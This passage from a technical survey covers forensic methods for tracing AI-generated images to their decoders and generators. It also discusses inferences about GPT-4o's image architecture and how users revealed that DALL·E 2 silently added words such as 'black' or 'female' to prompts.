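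Ricker and colleagues also measured how well the error separates generated images from real photographs. They used average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for guessing when the two groups are the same size. With Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder, all three Midjourney versions scored at least 0.997. But with Kandinsky's autoencoder, Midjourney 4 scored 0.927, while images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored only 0.623. So something other than a shared decoder probably made Midjourney's images easy to reconstruct. One possible cause is size, because the Midjourney images were 1,024 pixels wide and the photographs were 512-pixel crops. The subjects also differed, since nobody outside Midjourney could generate images to match the photographs.

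A plain area, such as a logo or a clear sky, provides little evidence either way because any autoencoder can restore it well. Ricker and colleagues cut images into patches of 128 by 128 pixels and estimated each patch's complexity from its file size as a JPEG. The reconstruction error rose with complexity in real photographs but much less in generated images, so the two differed most in detailed areas.

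The choice of $d$ matters too. Ricker and colleagues mainly used LPIPS, which compares two images by the activations they produce inside an image-recognition network. When they replaced it with the average squared difference between pixels, average precision for Stable Diffusion 1.1 fell from 0.959 to 0.534, barely better than guessing.

Ricker and colleagues also tried including part of the denoising process in the reconstruction. One or two steps made almost no difference, and more steps made the results worse. An investigator can therefore use the autoencoder alone, which is often easier to obtain than the image model. The researchers suggest that companies publish only their autoencoders, so that others can recognise the images while the more valuable image model stays private.

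The error can also be mapped across the picture. When the team used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to fill in rectangles within real photographs, the filled areas had visibly lower errors than their surroundings. For a closed editing service, such a map could help show whether a decoder processed the whole picture or only the edited part.

### Eight autoencoders and matched photographs

In *Déjà VAE*, Pandey (2026) ran a more careful version of the test, with eight autoencoders and photographs the same size as the generated images. Pandey also wrote down the expected results before scoring any images.

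The images came from Synthbuster, a collection by Quentin Bammey with 1,000 images from each of nine generators. Each prompt describes a camera photograph, and the files are stored without lossy compression. For each generator, Pandey took 200 images and the 200 photographs their prompts describe, then cropped and shrank each photograph to the same size as the matching generated image.

To measure change, Pandey used DINOv3, a large vision network that turns an image into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$. The score compares the lists from before and after the autoencoder:

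$$s(x) = -\log\Big(1-\cos\big(\phi(x),\,\phi(D(E(x)))\big)\Big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so a high score means the image barely changed. The numbers come from DINOv3's middle layers, where blur doesn't raise the score as it does with pixel differences. When Pandey blurred real photographs, a score based on pixel differences rated a random blurred photograph as more likely to be generated than a random sharp one 98% of the time, compared with 31% for a score based on one of DINOv3's middle layers.

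For each generator and each autoencoder, Pandey set the threshold so that the test flagged 5% of the matched photographs, then counted how many generated images it flagged. The table lists, for each generator, the two autoencoders with which the test flagged the most images.

| Generator | Decoder it uses | Highest share flagged | Next highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.3 | Stable Diffusion 1 | Stable Diffusion 1: 99.5% | Stable Diffusion 2: 21.0% |
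| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1 | Stable Diffusion 1: 99.0% | Stable Diffusion 2: 26.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 2: 95.0% | SDXL 0.9: 41.0% |
| Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) | SDXL 1.0 | SDXL 1.0: 100% | Stable Diffusion 2: 12.0% |
| DALL·E 3 | OpenAI's released decoder (unconfirmed) | OpenAI's released decoder: 34.5% | Stable Diffusion 2 and a Flux-family autoencoder: 32.5% each |
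| Midjourney 5 | Not public | Stable Diffusion 2: 91.0% | Flux-family autoencoder: 63.5% |
| Adobe Firefly | Not public | Stable Diffusion 2: 8.5% | Flux-family autoencoder: 8.0% |
| DALL·E 2 | None | OpenAI's released decoder: 44.0% | Stable Diffusion 2: 22.0% |
| GLIDE | None | DC-AE: 41.5% | Flux-family autoencoder: 23.5% |

The first two rows show that the test can distinguish closely related decoders. Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 have the same encoder, and developers made the second decoder by training the first one further. Yet the test flagged about 99% of the images with the right decoder and 21% to 26% with the other.

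The last two rows are for DALL·E 2 and GLIDE, two older OpenAI models that generate pixels directly and have no autoencoder. One of the eight candidates still flagged more than 40% of each model's images. A rate of 40% is therefore not evidence that a generator uses a particular decoder, even though it is eight times the rate for photographs.

### What a match and a failure to match are worth

Pandey had predicted that each of the first five generators would match its own decoder best. This held clearly for the first three but failed for SDXL. Using the SDXL autoencoder that Pandey had chosen, the test flagged only 7.0% of SDXL's images, hardly more than the 5% of photographs it flagged.

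The prediction failed because the official SDXL release contains two copies of the autoencoder with slightly different weights, and Pandey had tested the wrong one, labelled 0.9 in the table. The other copy flagged 100% of the same images. Pandey found this match only by looking for an explanation after the prediction had failed, which is usually a reason for caution, but the result is hard to dismiss because the second copy flagged no more than 23.5% of any other generator's images.

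An investigator with only the first copy would have wrongly concluded that SDXL doesn't use its own autoencoder, so a failure to match is weak evidence. A company could also make the match disappear by training a public autoencoder a little further, without changing anything a customer would notice.

A strong match is stronger evidence than a failure to match, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a product uses some version of a public autoencoder and, if it does, a 50% chance that they have the right version. Their copy always gives a strong match if it is the right version, and does so 2% of the time otherwise. A strong match then raises the probability that the product uses some version of the autoencoder from 50% to about 96%, while a failure to match lowers it only to about 33%.

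The method failed in this way on Firefly. The best candidate flagged 17 of 200 Firefly images, when the threshold alone would be expected to flag about ten. Adobe may have built its own autoencoder, modified a public one, or generated pixels directly. The service may also enlarge or sharpen its images after decoding them, which would hide the decoder's trace. The result is consistent with all of these possibilities, and only makes it unlikely that Firefly used one of the eight autoencoders and left its output unaltered.

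Pandey also trained a detector on real photographs and their autoencoder copies. It flagged 98.3% of Firefly's images, but it also flagged 93.7% of the images from DALL·E 2, which has no autoencoder. As with attribution classifiers, the detector's success therefore doesn't identify a component, such as a shared autoencoder.

The DALL·E 3 result is stranger because OpenAI has released a decoder for that model. The decoder takes the same kind of compressed array as Stable Diffusion's decoder but produces the pixels in two denoising steps. It flagged 69 of 200 DALL·E 3 images, while Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder and the Flux-family one flagged 65 each, a difference that could easily be chance. OpenAI's decoder also flagged more images from DALL·E 2 than from DALL·E 3. Pandey cannot confirm that OpenAI's service ran the released version, so the test may have used the wrong copy here too.

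The decoder's design may also explain the result. The decoder adds random noise at each of its two steps, so it may not return a picture unchanged even if it produced that picture. Pandey suggests this but didn't test it. One could test it directly by making pictures with the released decoder and seeing whether the method recognises them. If it doesn't, the method will also fail on other systems that finish their images with a randomised decoder.

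The evidence on Midjourney is much stronger. Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder flagged 91.0% of the version 5 images, close to the 95.0% it flagged of Stable Diffusion 2's own images. In Pandey's main comparison, no wrong autoencoder flagged more than 41% of the images from any of the four Stable Diffusion models. Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder was also the closest candidate for 81.5% of the Midjourney images. The AEROBLADE result, from different images and a different measure of change, also supports this match.

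Even so, Pandey draws no conclusion about Midjourney's decoder. Midjourney's design isn't public, so there is no known answer to check the result against. Wrong decoders can also score very high under other conditions. Pandey repeated the test with photographs that were cropped to size instead of shrunk, using only the five generators with a predicted decoder, which excluded Midjourney. The right decoder still scored best for all four Stable Diffusion models, but SDXL 0.9's decoder now flagged 81.0% of Stable Diffusion 2's images. It also flagged 78.5% of DALL·E 3's images, while OpenAI's released decoder flagged 38.0%.

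Midjourney's results also don't quite resemble those of a known match. The Flux-family autoencoder flagged 63.5% of Midjourney's images but only 21.5% of Stable Diffusion 2's. This suggests that Midjourney's images are fairly easy for any autoencoder to reconstruct. The results from Kandinsky's autoencoder in the AEROBLADE test suggested the same.

The most likely explanation is still that Midjourney 4 to 5.1 used Stable Diffusion 2's decoder or one very close to it. As HiDream's case showed, sharing an autoencoder would not mean that Midjourney's image model was derived from Stable Diffusion. These tests do not cover Midjourney's later versions, including the current V8.2.

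### Resizing, JPEG compression and blur

Small changes to a file can remove the trace. In the four-pixel example, cropping one pixel from the left of 12, 12, 20, 20 makes the first pair 12 and 20. The autoencoder turns that pair into 16 and 16, so a picture it used to reproduce exactly now has an error of 4. Many real autoencoders work on a grid of eight-pixel blocks, so Pandey lines up every crop with that grid. Resizing is harder to undo because it blends neighbouring pixels.

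Pandey measured how altering images affects detection, using detectors trained on photographs and their autoencoder copies. One detector, which compares each image with its copy, detected 97.4% of unaltered images from Midjourney and two models that use Stable Diffusion 1's autoencoder. Shrinking the images to three quarters of their width lowered that share by only 2.7 percentage points. Shrinking them and then saving them as JPEGs at quality 75 lowered it by 19.0 points, and enlarging them by half lowered it by 24.5. In a test on a wider set of generators, a mild blur reduced the share detected from 78.1% to 55.6%.

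The loss from enlargement matters especially for closed generators, because a customer can avoid extra compression by downloading the original file but cannot get the image from before any upscaling.

Compression can also create false matches. In GenImage, a widely used test collection, the photographs are JPEGs and the generated images are lossless PNGs. When Pandey used the files unchanged, the test with Kandinsky's autoencoder flagged 90% to 97% of the images from models that use Stable Diffusion 1's unrelated autoencoder. The figure fell to between 16% and 25% after Pandey saved every file as a JPEG at quality 95, so the test had mostly been separating JPEGs from PNGs.

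In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) found that compression seemed to improve one reconstruction score on GenImage, but most of the improvement disappeared once real and generated images had the same compression history. A standard set-up could also do very well on one generator and worse than chance on the Stable Diffusion family. An investigator should therefore test the method on open models, with files handled in the same way, before trusting its result on a closed one.

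The photographs used for comparison can matter just as much. Ricker and colleagues reported that AEROBLADE detected 96% to 99.5% of Stable Diffusion images at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of photographs. When Pandey ran it on Synthbuster's original files, it detected only 7.0% to 8.5% of the images from three Stable Diffusion models, although it had the right autoencoders. Pandey used different photographs and smaller crops, and did not establish which change caused the drop. The discrepancy makes the near-perfect detection scores hard to rely on, but it doesn't affect AEROBLADE's finding about which autoencoder fits Midjourney best, because that comparison uses no photographs.

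Pandey tried seven autoencoders on Chameleon, a collection of web images whose generators are unknown, and found no match. The best autoencoder flagged 37%. Either the right autoencoders were missing or earlier resizing and compression had removed the trace. An investigator who has only the image usually can't tell which explanation is correct.

### LatentTracer and AEDR: accuracy and cost

A single pass through an autoencoder has a weakness, because the encoder only estimates the compressed array that the decoder started from. Some of the error therefore comes from the encoder's mistake, even when the decoder is the right one. LatentTracer, the method of Wang, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *How to Trace Latent Generative Model Generated Images without Artificial Watermark?*, searches for a better array:

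$$a^* = \arg\min_a\, d\big(D(a),\,x\big)$$

The method starts with the encoder's estimate of the array, decodes it, and adjusts the array to bring the result closer to $x$. After 100 rounds, it attributes the image to the decoder if the remaining error is below a threshold set using 100 images that the candidate model generated. The search took 21 to 30 seconds per image on four open models when it started from the encoder's estimate, compared with 88 to 121 seconds from a random array.

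In tests on older open models, mostly versions of Stable Diffusion, LatentTracer told one model's images from another's with 93.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It also worked fairly well on damaged files. In one comparison between Stable Diffusion 2 and 1.5, accuracy fell from about 98% on clean images to 94.1% with JPEG quality 80, 89.3% with quality 50, and 78.4% with the heaviest blur. Zhenting Wang and colleagues left out pairs of models with the same autoencoder, which the method isn't designed to separate.

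LatentTracer does much worse on newer models. Their decoders are so good that the search can reproduce almost any picture, including real photographs, and a small error no longer means much. AEDR, from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AEDR*, avoids this problem by comparing two passes through the autoencoder:

$$t = \frac{d(x_1,\,x)}{d(x_2,\,x_1)}, \qquad x_1 = D(E(x)), \quad x_2 = D(E(x_1))$$

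If the decoder produced $x$, both passes change the picture by about the same small amount, so $t$ is close to 1. If it didn't, the first pass makes a larger change to bring the picture into a form the decoder can produce, and the second pass makes a smaller one. For example, a first error of 0.0008 and a second of 0.0002 would give $t = 4$. The ratio also cancels much of the effect of the picture's content, since a plain picture has small errors in both passes. AEDR then multiplies $t$ by a measure of how uniform the picture is, to correct for the rest of that effect.

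Because of this cancelling, AEDR can use squared pixel differences, which worked badly in AEROBLADE. In a test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, they gave 99.4% accuracy, compared with 90.7% for LPIPS.

Chao Wang and colleagues ran both methods on eight open models. AEDR distinguished one model's images from another's with an average accuracy of 95.1%, compared with 70.4% for LatentTracer. The table shows the time per image and the accuracy, averaged over other models' images and real photographs, for five of the eight models.

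| Model tested for | LatentTracer | AEDR |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 91.4%, 29.9 s | 98.5%, 0.27 s |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 64.0%, 162.9 s | 99.5%, 1.25 s |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 49.0%, 29.9 s | 96.7%, 0.69 s |
| FLUX.1-dev | 52.1%, 30.6 s | 96.7%, 0.68 s |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 93.1%, 48.1 s | 82.9%, 0.39 s |

Testing an archive of 10,000 images for Stable Diffusion 1.5 would take about three and a half days with LatentTracer and 45 minutes with AEDR. Both methods must repeat the work for every candidate generator. On their own hardware, Livne and colleagues timed AEDR at 0.27 seconds per image with two candidates and 1.87 seconds with eight. Their patch classifier took about 3 milliseconds regardless of the number of candidates.

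AEDR's average is high, but it performs poorly on some pairs of models. It wrongly attributed 117 of 500 Stable Diffusion XL images to FLUX.1-dev. An investigator who got a positive result for FLUX.1-dev would also need to run the Stable Diffusion XL test and see which model fits better.

Neither team tested its method on a closed generator. For a suspected latent diffusion model, AEDR is the better choice because it is faster and handles recent autoencoders. Kandinsky is the exception in the table because its autoencoder is quantised, meaning it replaces each part of the compressed array with the nearest entry from a fixed list. This rounding adds error to both passes, which makes their ratio less informative. LatentTracer did better on Kandinsky, but on VQ-Diffusion, another model with a quantised autoencoder, it scored 54.4%, against 90.9% for AEDR. In its own team's tests, LatentTracer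 reached 98.4% on the quantised autoencoder of an autoregressive model, although the test images were re-encoded photographs rather than images the model had generated. Autoregressive generators often use such a list to turn images into tokens, so an investigator who suspects a closed system is autoregressive has reason to try both methods.

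## Inferring the generation process: the case of GPT-4o

Even a perfect autoencoder match doesn't show how a system produced the compressed array, because diffusion and autoregressive models can both pass their results to the same decoder. OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025 without a technical paper, and researchers tried to work out how it produces the array. One team concluded in April that the system finishes its pictures with a diffusion head, and another argued in May for a design without one. Both accepted that the main part of the system is autoregressive, as OpenAI had already stated. Some good evidence supports a diffusion head, but most of it comes from a hint that OpenAI published, and the experiment on GPT-4o's images adds little.

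### The clues available in March 2025

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published before the image generator was released, describes GPT-4o as an "autoregressive omni model" in which one neural network processes all inputs and outputs, including images. The March 2025 addendum contrasts the new autoregressive generator with DALL·E, a diffusion model.

Neither statement excludes a hybrid, since a company could reasonably call a system with a diffusion head autoregressive. A separate diffusion head is less consistent with the claim about one neural network. But any system that generates images as tokens needs something to turn them into pixels, and OpenAI made that claim months before it released the image generator.

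A sample picture gave a more specific hint. The first image in OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), shows a woman writing on a glass whiteboard. A small diagram at the bottom right of the board runs from tokens to a transformer (the type of network behind chatbots), then to diffusion, then to pixels. The diagram came from the prompt, not from the model. OpenAI printed the prompt beside the picture, and it dictates all the writing on the board.

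So the hint came from whoever wrote the prompt. That makes it better evidence than text the model came up with itself, because OpenAI's staff know how the system works and the model may lack that information. The text on the board starts with "Suppose", goes through the pros and cons of modelling text, pixels and sound with one big transformer, and suggests two fixes, one of which is to "compose autoregressive prior with a powerful decoder". Someone could write that about a design OpenAI had only considered, but it would be an odd choice for the top of a launch announcement if the product worked in some other way.

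Users could also watch each picture form. heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o* describes two phases, in which a coarse picture quickly emerges from noise and the final version then appears line by line from the top. Observers proposed different designs that could explain this preview. Yan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-ImgEval*, noted that the gradual sharpening would fit next-scale prediction, an autoregressive method that draws a small blurry picture and then refines it. Lambert (2025), in *GPT-4o's images and lessons from native input-output multimodality*, reported a best guess that an autoregressive model lays down patches from top left to bottom right, and a diffusion model then starts from that rough picture instead of random noise. The line-by-line phase would also fit an autoregressive model with no diffusion stage.

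The preview might also have been just an animation. An investigator could partly test this by saving the preview frames and comparing them with the finished file. Rows that changed after they appeared would show that the system wasn't simply writing final pixels in order, but unchanged rows wouldn't establish that the preview showed the real process.

Generation speed was also inconclusive. OpenAI warned that images often took up to a minute, which could mean either thousands of tokens generated one after another or many denoising steps in a large model.

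### Next-scale prediction and the diffusion head

Yan and colleagues narrowed the possibilities to two. In next-scale prediction, the model generates a whole grid of tokens at a time, starting with a very coarse one:

$$p(r_1,\dots,r_K \mid c) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(r_k \mid r_1,\dots,r_{k-1}, c)$$

Here $r_k$ is the complete grid at scale $k$ and $c$ is the prompt. Each grid after the first holds corrections to the ones before it. For example, if a row of four pixels has values 10, 14, 20, 24, the coarsest grid stores their average, 17. The next stores a correction for each half, −5 and +5, which gives 12, 12, 22, 22. The last stores −2, +2, −2, +2, which restores the row. Real systems do this to a compressed array and round the corrections to a limited set of values, so some error remains. A decoder then produces the pixels in one pass.

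In the hybrid design, the diffusion head estimates the noise at each step with the autoregressive model's tokens $h$ as its instructions:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\, t,\, h)$$

The term "diffusion head" can also refer to a smaller component that generates each token by diffusion. Yan and colleagues compare the tokens GPT-4o probably uses to those of MAR, an open method that works this way. An ordinary decoder could then turn the finished tokens into pixels. Diffusion would not be the last step in producing the pixels, so its trace might look quite different.

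### The GPT-ImgEval classifier

To decide between the two designs, Yan and colleagues generated 10,000 images with a next-scale generator and 10,000 with a diffusion head. They trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart, then ran it on images from GPT-4o. OpenAI didn't yet offer an API for image generation, so the researchers wrote scripts that typed prompts into the ChatGPT website, opening a new window for each prompt so that earlier ones couldn't influence the result.

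The classifier consistently labelled GPT-4o's images as diffusion-generated, which Yan and colleagues called strong empirical evidence for a diffusion head. A later open model, BLIP3-o, uses the design they had inferred.

Both training sets used the same prompts, from a benchmark called GenEval that consists of short requests such as "a photo of two clocks", so the classifier couldn't succeed just by learning that one set contained more clocks. But Yan and colleagues don't name the two generators or report how often the classifier was right about images it hadn't seen in training. Even if it was almost perfect on those two generators, it might have been no better than guessing on a third whose design was known.

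A larger problem is that the classifier, like any closed-set classifier, could only output one of its two labels, even if GPT-4o used a third design. That design might be an autoregressive model that generates tokens in reading order and uses an ordinary decoder, or the same model followed by a diffusion-based upscaler. With the upscaler, the label "diffusion" would correctly describe the final processing step, but there would be no diffusion head.

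The two training sets may also have differed in ways unrelated to the generation process. Unless Yan and colleagues matched them, the generators had different autoencoders, and perhaps different image sizes or upscaling steps, all of which leave traces that a classifier can learn. Lin, Geng and colleagues (2025) found in *VTBench* that tokenizers (networks that turn pictures into tokens and back) generally lose fine texture when they use discrete tokens, which come from a limited set of values. A classifier could therefore learn to label an image "next-scale" if its fine detail is damaged and "diffusion" if it is clean. It would then label GPT-4o's sharp pictures "diffusion" regardless of how the system made them. heise online raises the similar possibility that OpenAI gave an autoregressive model the qualities people associate with diffusion.

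Yan and colleagues' own observations make upscaling a serious possibility. When they asked GPT-4o to return a blurry picture unchanged, it returned a sharp one. They took this as a sign of a built-in super-resolution (upscaling) step. If there was one, the classifier never received the diffusion head's direct output.

They also cite a detector called NPR, which looks for traces of enlargement. In the text, they report that NPR was 99% accurate on GPT-4o's images, but their results table gives 78.25%. In the table, NPR ranks fourth of seven detectors, barely ahead of one based on CLIP at 77.81%. If the table is right, a detector built to find enlargement had no particular advantage on these images. They also write that most detectors were over 95% accurate, but only one of the seven in the table was.

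### How far the verdict should move anyone

An example with invented numbers shows how much these problems matter. Suppose that the classifier would give a consistent verdict of "diffusion" with probability 0.98 if GPT-4o had a diffusion head. Suppose also that, because of differences in decoders and sharpening, it would give the same verdict with probability 0.6 if GPT-4o had some other design. Someone who started with even odds should then conclude:

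$$P(\text{head} \mid \text{verdict}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.98}{0.5 \times 0.98 + 0.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.62$$

So the verdict raises the probability only from 50% to about 62%, because a verdict of "diffusion" was likely either way.

Testing more images leaves the probability at about 62%, because the images aren't independent pieces of evidence. If the classifier treats clean texture as a sign of diffusion, it will make the same mistake on the ten-thousandth image as on the first. A consistent verdict therefore shows that GPT-4o's images resemble one another in whatever the classifier measures. If the images were independent evidence, each one would multiply the odds by 0.98/0.6, and the probability would exceed 99% after ten.

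The whiteboard diagram, a sentence that OpenAI wrote, probably deserves more weight than the classifier's analysis of the pixels. Someone who put the probability of a diffusion head at 80% because of the diagram would raise it only to about 87% after the classifier's verdict.

### Pictures that GPT-4o could not return unchanged

Yan and colleagues also tried to infer whether GPT-4o uses discrete or continuous tokens. Discrete tokens are often rounded to a fixed list, called a codebook, as in Kandinsky 2.1's quantised autoencoder. Continuous tokens are not rounded, so they can take any value. A model can pick a discrete token from a list, as a chatbot picks a word, but it needs another method to generate a continuous one. Diffusion is one such method, so evidence for continuous tokens would also support some kind of diffusion head.

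Yan and colleagues uploaded pictures and asked GPT-4o to reproduce them unchanged. The copies often differed from the originals in lighting, colour and people's faces, and sometimes in shape or cropping. The team reasoned that codebook tokenizers are known for reconstructing images well, so GPT-4o probably doesn't use one. They also cited the UniTok paper's claim that codebooks can make a model worse at understanding images, and GPT-4o understands them very well.

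*VTBench* contradicts the first step of this argument. Lin and colleagues tested tokenizers without the models that normally generate the tokens, and found that continuous ones reconstructed images better overall. They also gave GPT-4o the same pictures and asked it to recreate them exactly. The table shows results for 100 film posters that GPT-4o had made. PSNR measures how closely the pixels match, in decibels, and higher is better. The last column gives the share of characters that came out wrong, based on the model Qwen2.5-VL's reading of the text before and after.

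| System | Type of token | PSNR | Wrong characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | Continuous | 44.4 | 0.04% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Continuous | 38.9 | 0.04% |
| Infinity (larger version) | Discrete, next-scale | 39.3 | 0.4% |
| LlamaGen (512-pixel version) | Discrete, codebook | 27.4 | 51% |
| GPT-4o | Not public | 17.8 | 1.9% |

PSNR is $10\log_{10}(255^2/\text{MSE})$, where MSE is the average squared difference between pixel values. A score of 44.4 means a typical error of one to two steps out of 255, and a score of 17.8 means about 33 steps.

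The tokenizer probably isn't the cause of GPT-4o's poor copies. LlamaGen kept the pixels fairly close but garbled half the characters, while GPT-4o did much worse on the pixels and got nearly all the characters right. That is what one would expect if GPT-4o reads the poster and draws a new one. Even a small shift or crop would also lower the PSNR sharply, since each pixel would then be compared with its neighbour. If the tokenizer were the cause, the table would suggest that GPT-4o uses discrete tokens, the opposite of what Yan and colleagues concluded.

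The argument from understanding is weak too. A system can use one encoder to interpret uploaded images and a different set of tokens to generate new ones, so its ability to interpret images is weak evidence of what kind of tokens it generates. GPT-4o may well use continuous tokens, but these tests give little reason to think so.

Other editing behaviour is similarly limited as evidence of how GPT-4o generates images. GPT-4o offered a brush for marking the region to change, but Yan and colleagues found that it redrew the whole picture, shifting colours and textures far from the marked area. They suggest that a diffusion head would help explain this, since diffusion models can struggle to confine a change to a small region. But they also point out that ComfyUI, a common tool for running diffusion models, can make local edits. The shifts are good evidence that the service redrew the whole picture,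 but an autoregressive model without diffusion could also do that.

For the same reason, an investigator can't use this kind of editing to study the decoder in isolation. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o recreate 100 of its own pictures at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and the copies had a PSNR of only 15.4. If the service had only encoded and decoded the pictures, the copies should have been very close to the originals.

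In the same test, the public FLUX.1-dev autoencoder scored 41.5 for reconstructing GPT-4o's pictures and 41.6 for ordinary photographs, and Stable Diffusion 3.5's scored 38.5 and 38.8. If GPT-4o had used either decoder, the matching autoencoder should have reconstructed its pictures more accurately than the photographs. The scores are only weak evidence against a match, because Lin and colleagues had resized the photographs, which can make them smoother and easier to reconstruct, and because squared pixel differences worked badly for this purpose in the AEROBLADE tests. Infinity's next-scale tokenizer did score higher on GPT-4o's pictures than on photographs, 37.6 against 36.0, but a difference in subject matter could easily produce that reduction of about 17% in the typical error.

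### VTBench's alternative, and where the two agree

Lin and colleagues inferred that GPT-4o has a unified autoregressive design, in which one model handles both text and images. They thought its final stage was more likely to be a next-scale tokenizer than a diffusion decoder.

Some of the evidence comes from a test in which Lin and colleagues gave GPT-4o images of scientific abstracts that were too distorted to read properly and asked it to recreate them without alteration. Diffusion-based editing systems tended to copy the damage, but GPT-4o didn't. When asked to transcribe the damaged text, it wrote fluent scientific prose, probably because a model with a good command of language was filling in the illegible parts.

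This is evidence that the system has an autoregressive language model at its centre, but it doesn't show which decoder the system uses. A diffusion head draws whatever its tokens specify, so if the language model has already turned a smudge into a clean word, the head will draw a clean word. Comparing GPT-4o with the other editing systems can't isolate the drawing method, because they also differ in how well they understand text.

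Much of what the two teams concluded is therefore compatible. Both propose that an autoregressive model plans the picture, which matches OpenAI's description. They disagree about the last stage, but even there their ideas are compatible in principle, because a system could predict its tokens scale by scale and then pass them to a diffusion decoder. Yan and colleagues' experiment couldn't detect this combination because it treated next-scale prediction and diffusion as alternatives. The two teams can't both be right, however, if Lin and colleagues' preferred design uses an ordinary decoder to produce the final pixels.

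The high quality of GPT-4o's pictures doesn't settle this either. Yan and colleagues regard rich texture and natural scenes as typical of diffusion. Lin and colleagues' finding that most discrete tokenizers damage such detail would support that view, but Infinity's discrete tokenizer came close to the continuous autoencoders on the posters. A company with more data and computing power could have built a better discrete tokenizer than any public in 2025.

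### Experiments that would strengthen the claim

Better controls could make the classifier's result much more informative. The simplest would be to test the classifier on other generators with published designs. Yan and colleagues' benchmark tables include suitable open models, such as Janus-Pro, listed as autoregressive, and Orthus, listed as autoregressive with a diffusion head. If the classifier labeled every hybrid as diffusion and every purely autoregressive model as autoregressive, whatever decoder they used, it would probably be responding to the generation process. In the invented example, suppose such tests reduced the chance of a wrong "diffusion" label from 0.6 to 0.1. The same result on GPT-4o would then raise the probability of diffusion from 50% to about 91%.

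Another control would separate the effects of the generation process from those of later processing. The investigator could pass both training sets through the same autoencoder and upscaler, then save them at the same size and in the same file format. If the classifier could still distinguish the two sets, the difference between them would have survived this shared final stage. The investigator could also enlarge and sharpen the next-scale images and check whether the classifier then labelled them "diffusion". If it did, the sharpening in GPT-4o's images would be enough to explain the original result.

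Neither control uses a closed service, which may process its images in ways that outsiders can't copy. DALL·E 3 would have been a useful control, because OpenAI describes DALL·E as a diffusion model and still offered it in ChatGPT when GPT-4o's generator came out. If the classifier had labeled DALL·E 3's images "next-scale", that would have shown that it fails on OpenAI's images. A "diffusion" label would have been less useful, since a classifier that labels every clean image "diffusion" would give the same result.

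The classifier also needs a "neither" output. An investigator could test this by leaving some designs out of the training data, as Livne and colleagues did with generators.

### What is known about GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana

OpenAI has since become less forthcoming. When it released GPT Image 2 in April 2026, it called the system a "generalist model" and "GPT for images". It declined to say whether the model was diffusion, autoregressive or a hybrid, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. Neurohive's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* reports that Boyuan Chen, who led the research, described the architecture as "revamped from scratch" but also wouldn't name the approach.

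Chen's "revamped from scratch" remark is a good reason not to apply conclusions about GPT-4o to the newer models. Commentators' guesses about how those models work contradict each other. Trilogy AI's *How the Machines Finally Learned to Draw* describes GPT Image 2 as producing tokens and then turning them into an image with a small diffusion decoder. Classmethod's *Image Generation AI Architecture Showdown* lists GPT Image 1, 1.5 and 2 together as purely autoregressive. OpenAI has confirmed neither description of GPT Image 2, and Chen's remark, which Trilogy AI also quotes, is consistent with both.

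Even for the first model, secondhand accounts can go further than the original statement. In *Nano Banana can be prompt engineered for extremely nuanced AI image generation*, Willison quotes Max Woolf describing gpt-image-1, the developers' name for GPT-4o's image model, as autoregressive, and concludes that it and Google's Nano Banana "are no longer diffusion models". That conclusion would be wrong for any autoregressive system with a diffusion head, because such a system is still partly a diffusion model.

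*Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, describes Google's Nano Banana 2 as a mixture-of-experts transformer based on the language model Gemini 3 Flash. A mixture-of-experts network uses only some of its parts for each token. This description suggests a close link between the image generator and the language model, but it doesn't establish how the generator produces images, since diffusion models can also be built from transformers.

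The article also reports that Nano Banana 2 can produce pictures of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels and outputs at most 4,000 tokens. If one picture uses all of them, each token covers about 4,200 pixels, a patch roughly 65 pixels on a side and five times the area that a token covers in the original Nano Banana. This leaves even more of the fine detail to the final stage, a decoder or an upscaler. That stage could be a diffusion model, but the token count doesn't show whether it is.

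## Recovering prompts, hidden instructions and random seeds

Closed generators sometimes draw words that the user never typed, and a few of these words were instructions that the provider had added to the request. Those instructions are direct evidence of prompt rewriting, which researchers can't detect from an image's texture. Researchers have also tried to recover the full prompt and random seed from an image. They can often find a prompt that produces a similar image, but rarely the original wording, and they have recovered seeds only from open models.

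### The words on DALL·E 2's signs

On 18 July 2022, OpenAI announced a "new technique" to make DALL·E 2's pictures of people more diverse. In *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, OpenAI wrote that it applied the technique "at the system level" when a prompt described a person, such as a firefighter, without giving a race or gender. With the technique, users in OpenAI's tests were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI didn't explain how the technique worked, so a reader could easily have assumed that the company had changed the image model.

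The same day, a Twitter user named Andy Baio gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". The model returned people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian", as Offert and Phan recount in *A Sign That Spells* (2022). Richard Zhang of Adobe Research tried "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK", according to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022). A similar request for pixel art produced a woman with a sign that read "FEMALE".

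The test works because Zhang's prompt stops mid-sentence. If the provider appends "black", the image model receives a complete instruction to write that word. With a prompt such as "a firefighter", the extra word would only change the person's appearance, and the user couldn't tell whether that happened by chance.

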